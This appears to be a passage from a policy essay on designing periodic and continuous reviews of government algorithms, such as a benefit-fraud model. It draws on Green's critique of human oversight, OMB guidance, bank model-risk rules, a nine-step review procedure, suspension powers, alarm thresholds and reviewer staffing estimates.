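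Kaplan argues that an AI reviewer's errors matter less in before-and-after comparisons, because errors it makes on both versions of a system largely cancel out. The fraud agency should therefore avoid changing its AI reviewer and the model under review at the same time, or it won't know which one caused a difference in the scores. The errors don't cancel if the change involves something the reviewer misses. If both models still use the old earnings limit after parliament raises it, the reviewer will approve the same mistake before and after every update.

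None of these experiments tested whether an AI reviewer finds harms in a government system that people would have missed. An agency could test this by planting errors, as it can with its caseworkers. Officials should also read a random sample of the records that the AI reviewer passes, as investigators should check some claims that the fraud model doesn't flag.

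## How should a review be designed?

Even when an agency knows how to test a system, it has to decide when to review it, who will review it and what to do after a bad result. The sharpest disagreement is about timing, though some critics doubt that human review protects anyone.

### Fixed dates or continuous monitoring

Civil rights groups have mostly wanted duties that agencies can't easily avoid. Upturn (2023), a group that works on technology and justice, welcomed OMB's plan to require tests for discrimination, and pointed out that such tests had identified ways to reduce racial disparities in the models that select Americans for tax audits. But it warned that agencies had too much leeway to waive the minimum practices. A fixed date doesn't guarantee a review, since the yearly review of PATTERN slipped although a law required it. But an agency without any deadline would probably let its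 reviews slip further.

A yearly review can also be out of date by the time it is published. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026) argues that a parliament that examines the oversight of algorithms only once a session is "reviewing a historical record". For language models, *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) argues that audit evidence expires whenever the supplier changes the model. When a supplier gives notice that it is withdrawing a version, an agency should therefore treat the notice as a reason for a new audit and not leave it to the IT department.

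Some people would therefore monitor systems all the time and hold a review when the results suggest one is needed. The guidelines in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) recommend monitoring from launch to retirement, with closer attention to riskier systems. The goal is a short *mean time to detection*, the average time a problem lasts before somebody finds it. The guidelines also recommend rules on what to do, such as bringing in an external auditor, when that time exceeds a target. The fraud agency might set a target of three months.

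Continuous monitoring is difficult. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports on three workshops that the US standards agency NIST held in 2025 with federal staff and about 200 outside experts. Participants complained of high costs, too few qualified staff, learning the correct answers late or never, and a lack of agreed thresholds for acting. How often to monitor was still an open question. Monitoring also detects only what someone decided to measure, so a dashboard of error rates would not have shown Australian officials that the law on cancelling payments had changed.

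Annual reviews and reviews after changes work better together. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which is about companies that build the most advanced models, recommends automated monitoring for things that change quickly, such as settings and user behaviour, and occasional deep reviews for things that change slowly, such as governance and safety culture. Each approval would also state the conditions under which it is valid, including the model version, and which changes require a new evaluation. There is no consensus yet on how large a change must be to require one.

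More reviews also take more time from the people who run the system. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) notes that every audit involves interviews, document requests and follow-up work. It suggests auditing more often after an incident, until auditors can confirm that the fix has lasted. A benefit agency could combine these ideas by allowing monitoring results to bring a review forward but never to postpone it.

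### Green's objection to human oversight

Green's survey of 41 policies covered 23 laws or bills, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten documents about risk scores in criminal justice and in Allegheny County's child protection service. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, as EU data protection law does. An agency can get around these restrictions by having somebody click "approve". Another fourteen emphasise that officials keep their discretion. The other seven call for "meaningful" human involvement but don't define it precisely. It roughly means that officials can disagree with the system, understand it and weigh other information.

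Green finds that people mostly can't do what these policies ask of them. Green also finds that the policies make faulty systems look safe to adopt, and shift the blame from the leaders who chose a system to the staff who operate it. For example, Detroit police arrested the wrong man after a false facial recognition match. The police chief, who had also admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, blamed "sloppy investigative work".

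Green proposes two stages before an agency can use an algorithm in high-stakes decisions. In the first, the agency must justify the use in writing. It has to show that society shouldn't ban the use outright, that the decision doesn't depend too heavily on individual judgement, and that the algorithm is reliable enough for the stakes. If officials are going to oversee the algorithm, the agency also needs evidence that they can. Green suggests testing this in laboratory experiments, first with ordinary people and then with officials. He would assume that oversight doesn't work until an agency shows that it does.

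In the second stage, the public or an elected body decides whether to approve the system. Green's example for local governments is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments have needed the council's approval for surveillance technology since 2018. A federal agency could publish its plan, take comments and respond to them, as it does when it writes regulations.

Green's evidence is about case-level review. He defines human oversight as a person's judgement at the moment an algorithm makes a specific prediction. He also wants agencies to keep monitoring after launch, for example by checking overrides for racial disparities. The second flaw he identifies, that oversight can make a system look safer than it is, could affect periodic reviews too. When DWP reported that its fairness analysis had raised no "immediate concerns", the fact that it had done a review made the system look safer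 than the unpublished figures justified.

One reply to Green is that whether oversight works depends on the conditions. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) groups these conditions into the system's design, the person overseeing it and the setting where they work. The field studies fit this view, since Allegheny's screeners resisted many wrong scores, while most judges in one large city made worse decisions when they overrode the scores they were given. Green accepts that better design may help but doubts that it can fix the problem, partly because judging an algorithm's prediction can be harder than making one's own.

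A practical problem with Green's proposal is that approval happens once. A council might approve a fraud model in January and by December be running a version it never approved, with a lower threshold and new training data. The proposal would be stronger if approval expired after a set period or a significant change, so that each renewal required a review.

### The cost of reviewing everything

Daniel Ho, Jennifer Pahlka and four other academics and former officials argued against uniform rules in a comment on OMB's 2023 draft (Stanford RegLab, 2023). They supported real-world and ongoing testing of AI, but feared that the draft would impose the same lengthy procedures on every tool in a benefits programme, including software that reads scanned letters or searches case files. In an extreme case, the postal service might have to let people opt out of software that reads handwritten digits,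 a technology dating from 1965. Ho told Government Executive that key parts of the guidance might end up "tying innovation up in red tape" (*Experts warn that OMB's AI guidance could slow federal adoption*, 2023).

Delay can also hurt claimants. Ho and his colleagues note in their comment that states paid 97% of unemployment claims on time before the pandemic, but less than 60% as claims surged. They also put the error rate in staff decisions on food benefits at 44%. If an agency spends a year reviewing a tool that would have halved those errors, the higher error rate continues for that year. They therefore wanted agencies to compare AI with the existing process instead of with perfection.

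In March 2025, a coalition led by the American Civil Liberties Union replied to the complaint about burdens, arguing that the minimum practices make agencies weigh risks against benefits and that federal law already requires some of this work (ACLU, 2025). OMB replaced the memorandum a month later. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2025) points out that the replacement kept much of the earlier structure, including the duty to meet the minimum practices or stop using the AI. Friedler had contributed to the earlier memorandum. An administration keen to cut bureaucracy kept this duty, which is some evidence that it was workable.

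These positions differ less than they seem to. Ho and his colleagues objected mainly to heavy procedures for low-risk tools, and few people would insist on a three-week review of a letter scanner. Their point about comparisons is also a good argument for periodic reviews, because an agency can't know whether the AI performs better than its staff until it has measured the errors of both.

### Fifteen years of model reviews in banks

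From 2011 to 2026, American banks worked under a standard of yearly review for the models they use to set prices, judge borrowers and estimate losses. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, jointly issued the standard as guidance, known by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7.

OCC (2011) told banks to review each model at least annually and to validate material changes. If the yearly reviewers found that earlier tests still held, they could simply confirm them. Banks would repeat the full validation at a longer fixed interval. This schedule suits a benefit agency too, because someone looks at every model each year without repeating all the work.

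The central idea was *effective challenge*, meaning critical analysis by people who know enough to find a model's faults, are independent enough to be objective, and have enough standing to get it changed. Bank reviewers were supposed to have explicit authority to challenge a model's developers and take problems to senior managers. The OCC suggested judging reviewers' influence by looking for cases in which a review had led the bank to change a model. It also said that independence "is not an end in itself", so developers could do some of the testing if an independent person examined it critically and did further checks.

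The OCC also warned that people who use a model are less likely to question results that benefit them. A fraud unit that reports its savings to ministers has the same problem. If staff often override the model, or their overrides consistently improve the results, the bank should consider rebuilding it.

Regulators replaced this guidance on 17 April 2026. The replacement, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, sets no fixed interval for reviews and lets the timing depend on the model's purpose and how much it changes. It still calls for effective challenge, but says that good validation depends more on rigour than on the reviewers' position in the organisation. It is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets and does not cover generative AI or agents. Supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for not following it.

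In its covering letter, the Federal Reserve cited 15 years of supervisory experience, industry feedback and advances in modelling, and said it wanted an approach tailored to each bank's risks. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) gives similar reasons and notes that the OCC had already told small community banks in 2025 that they didn't have to validate models yearly. Neither the new guidance nor the OCC's announcement gives figures on what the yearly reviews had found or cost, so the change is weak evidence about whether those reviews worked.

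Public agencies also have a reason not to drop the review interval as the banks have. In 2011, the OCC wrote that model risk is "ultimately borne by the bank as a whole". A bank that misjudges its borrowers loses its own money, so it has a strong motive to find out why. But when the fraud model wrongly flags a claimant, the claimant, not the agency, suffers most of the harm.

### A review in nine steps

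The table lists the steps in a full review of the fraud model. "Evidence" means that researchers or reviewers have found real faults by using the step. This is weaker support than a trial comparing agencies that take the step with agencies that don't would provide.

| Step | What the reviewers do | Support |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Change log | List every change since the last full review | Proposal, though banks also log changes |
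| 2. Random audit sample | Have investigators fully check claims drawn by chance | Strong statistical grounds |
| 3. Results by group | Compare flag rates and false flags between groups | Evidence: revealed the gaps in PATTERN and the UK advances model |
| 4. Overrides and appeals | Find out how overruled and appealed cases turned out | Evidence: bail research separated good overrides from bad ones |
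| 5. Planted errors | Count how many invented false flags the caseworkers catch | Proposal, based on laboratory methods |
| 6. Interviews | Ask staff and claimants what the records leave out | Proposal, supported by the complaints DUO ignored |
| 7. Legal check | Compare current law with what the system does | Proposal, supported by the Australian penalties case |
| 8. Written decision | Continue, change, suspend or retire the system | Proposal |
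| 9. Publication | Publish the results and the decision | Some evidence: let outsiders check PATTERN's results |

The change log comes first because it affects how reviewers interpret everything else. Suppose the agency lowered the threshold from 80 to 70 at the end of June, and 40% of flags were correct before the change but only 25% afterwards. If reviewers pool the year's flags, they get about 30%, which describes neither period. The log should also include events outside the agency's control. The Australian Government's *AI use case impact assessment* policy tells agencies to watch for changes by vendors and changes in regulation, and suggests using contracts to obtain information about updates.

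Investigators can spread the random audit sample over the year, checking perhaps 50 claims a month, so that reviewers don't have to wait for results. The sample includes some flagged claims that caseworkers released, and reviewers can also use it to compare groups and judge overrides.

The agency also needs to start planting errors months before the review. It should mix these false flags with invented claims that really are fraudulent, because a caseworker who releases every file would catch every false flag. Suppose caseworkers release 30 of 50 planted false flags but also 28 of 50 planted frauds. They are barely telling the two apart. The agency should use the results to judge the whole arrangement, including workloads and training. If managers punish individuals for missing planted files, staff will have a good reason to warn one another about them.

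Interviews should include flagged claimants who never appealed, since appeal records leave them out. Ho and his colleagues warned that special interests might capture consultations and that agencies might treat any criticism as a reason to halt a tool. Reviewers can reduce both risks by using what people tell them as leads. For example, if three claimants mention redundancy pay, reviewers can check how the model treated every redundancy claim in the sample.

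The legal check needs a lawyer and someone who can run the system. They could enter an invented claim with earnings of £900 a month, which the new law allows, and see whether the model still treats the earnings as suspicious. A lawyer who reads only the documentation might miss the problem, because the documentation can be out of date too.

The written decision should give each fault an owner and a deadline. Reviewers reported racial gaps in PATTERN three times, so the agency also needs a rule for faults that reviewers find again. For example, if a fault is still there at the next review, the rule could require the head of the agency to fix it within three months or publish the reasons for accepting it.

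An agency can publish error rates, group comparisons and its decision without revealing the threshold or the facts the model uses, since those details might help people cheat. It should also publish what the reviewers couldn't measure. For example, if the agency doesn't record where claimants were born, readers need to know that nobody checked for differences by birthplace.

### Who should review, and who can stop the system

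An internal review unit knows the programme and can get the data quickly, but its staff may depend for promotion on the people whose system they criticise, so the unit should report to someone other than the head of the fraud unit. An inspector general, the independent watchdog within a US agency, is better protected and can contradict managers, as the Small Business Administration's inspector general did over the agency's fraud model. But an inspector general can't examine every system each year.

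Outside auditors are less exposed to the agency's internal pressures, but they take longer to learn how a benefit works and rely on the agency for records. An agency that chooses and pays its own auditor can choose a lenient one.

The internal unit could sensibly do the regular reviews, with the inspector general repeating a few chosen at random. An outside auditor could examine the most dangerous systems every three years, and also any system in which a serious fault had lasted longer than the agency's target detection time. Nobody has tested this proposal against other arrangements.

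All of these reviewers need access to the data, the contract and investigators' time. Someone also needs the power to act on the reviewers' findings. Arthur Sidney, a lawyer who advises on AI governance, argues in FedScoop's *Just having a ‘human in the loop’ is not AI governance* that someone must be able to suspend a system and accept responsibility when it fails. OMB requires agencies to have a plan for discontinuing high-impact AI that isn't performing well enough, and to stop using it if they can't properly reduce the risk. OMB places these duties on the agency as a whole.

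Letting the reviewer stop the system directly might avoid delays like the one in Australia, where officials were slow to act on the warning about unlawful cancellations. But a reviewer may not know how a sudden stop would affect payments, and isn't the person who has to answer for the backlog.

A compromise is to let the reviewer order a temporary suspension that takes effect after five working days unless the head of the agency overrules it in a published decision. Managers could then no longer keep a system running just by delaying their response.

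An agency can suspend a system without switching everything off. The fraud agency could keep scoring claims but stop holding payments, so that claimants get their money while investigators look into the flagged claims. Another fallback is to switch to random checks, as DUO did. The agency should test whichever fallback it chooses before it needs it.

### Setting the limits in advance

Managers will find it easier to explain away a bad result if nobody has defined one beforehand. The fraud agency could set one limit that triggers an investigation and another that suspends payment holds.

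An agency might investigate whenever its model flags 70 or more of the 1,000 foreign-born claimants in a month. At the normal rate of 5%, the model would flag about 50, and the number would reach 70 by chance only about once in 25 years. If the number rose steadily from 50 in January to 100 in December, this rule would most likely trigger an investigation by June, six months before the yearly review.

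A high flag rate doesn't prove that the flags are wrong, so the second limit should depend on what investigators find. The agency might suspend payment holds for everyone if it is reasonably sure that fewer than 30% of the flags in any large group are right. In December, only 20 of the 100 flags for people born abroad were right, which puts the plausible range at about 13% to 29%, low enough for a suspension. If investigators had checked only 20 flags and found four right, the range would be about 8% to 42%, and the agency would need more cases before suspending the holds.

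*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* recommends recalibrating such thresholds at regular intervals, such as monthly or quarterly, and after updates. Recalibration keeps the thresholds relevant but can hide a slow decline. Suppose the agency resets its baseline every quarter and investigates only if flags rise by 20 above it. The counts in January, April, July and October would be about 50, 64, 77 and 91. No rise reaches 20, so the agency never investigates, even though the number of flags has nearly doubled. The agency should keep the baseline from its last full review until an independent reviewer agrees to change it.

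### A schedule for 60 systems

In the earlier example, an agency has 60 high-impact systems and too few reviewers. If its review team has four people, each working 35 hours a week for 48 weeks a year, it has 6,720 hours in total. A full review would take the team three weeks, or 420 hours. A short check would take 40 hours and cover only the change log, flag rates by group, overrides, complaints and changes in the law.

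| Type of system | Number of systems | Full reviews a year | Short checks a year | Staff hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can stop a payment or start an investigation before a person decides | 8 | 8 | 24 | 4,320 |
| Gives advice that an official considers before anything happens | 21 | 7 | 14 | 3,500 |
| Makes mistakes that are minor or quick to reverse | 31 | 4, chosen at random | 27 | 2,760 |
| Any system, after an alarm or significant modification | – | 4 | – | 1,680 |
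| Total | 60 | 23 | 65 | 12,260 |

The eight most dangerous systems get a full review every year and a short check in each of the other three quarters. The middle group gets a full review every three years and a short check in the years between. This schedule needs just under two teams, while a full review of every system each year would need almost four. If a caseworker spends two hours on each flag, checking the fraud model's 6,000 flags a year takes about as much staff time as the whole schedule.

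The lowest-risk group gets random reviews in case somebody has put a system in the wrong group. If eight of the 31 systems in that group had a serious fault, four random reviews would have about a 72% chance of including at least one of the eight. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes a similar arrangement for AI research organisations, in which auditors with a fixed budget choose most of their targets and pick some at random.

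The random audit sample adds the most work. If investigators check 600 cases a year for each of the eight most dangerous systems, at two hours a case, they need 9,600 hours a year. Agencies will be tempted to cut the sample first, but without it reviewers would know little about the cases a system missed.

With only one team, the agency could fully cover the eight most dangerous systems and give the other 52 a short check each year. That would leave 320 hours, too few for one full review when something goes wrong. An agency in that position should find more reviewers or use fewer high-impact systems.
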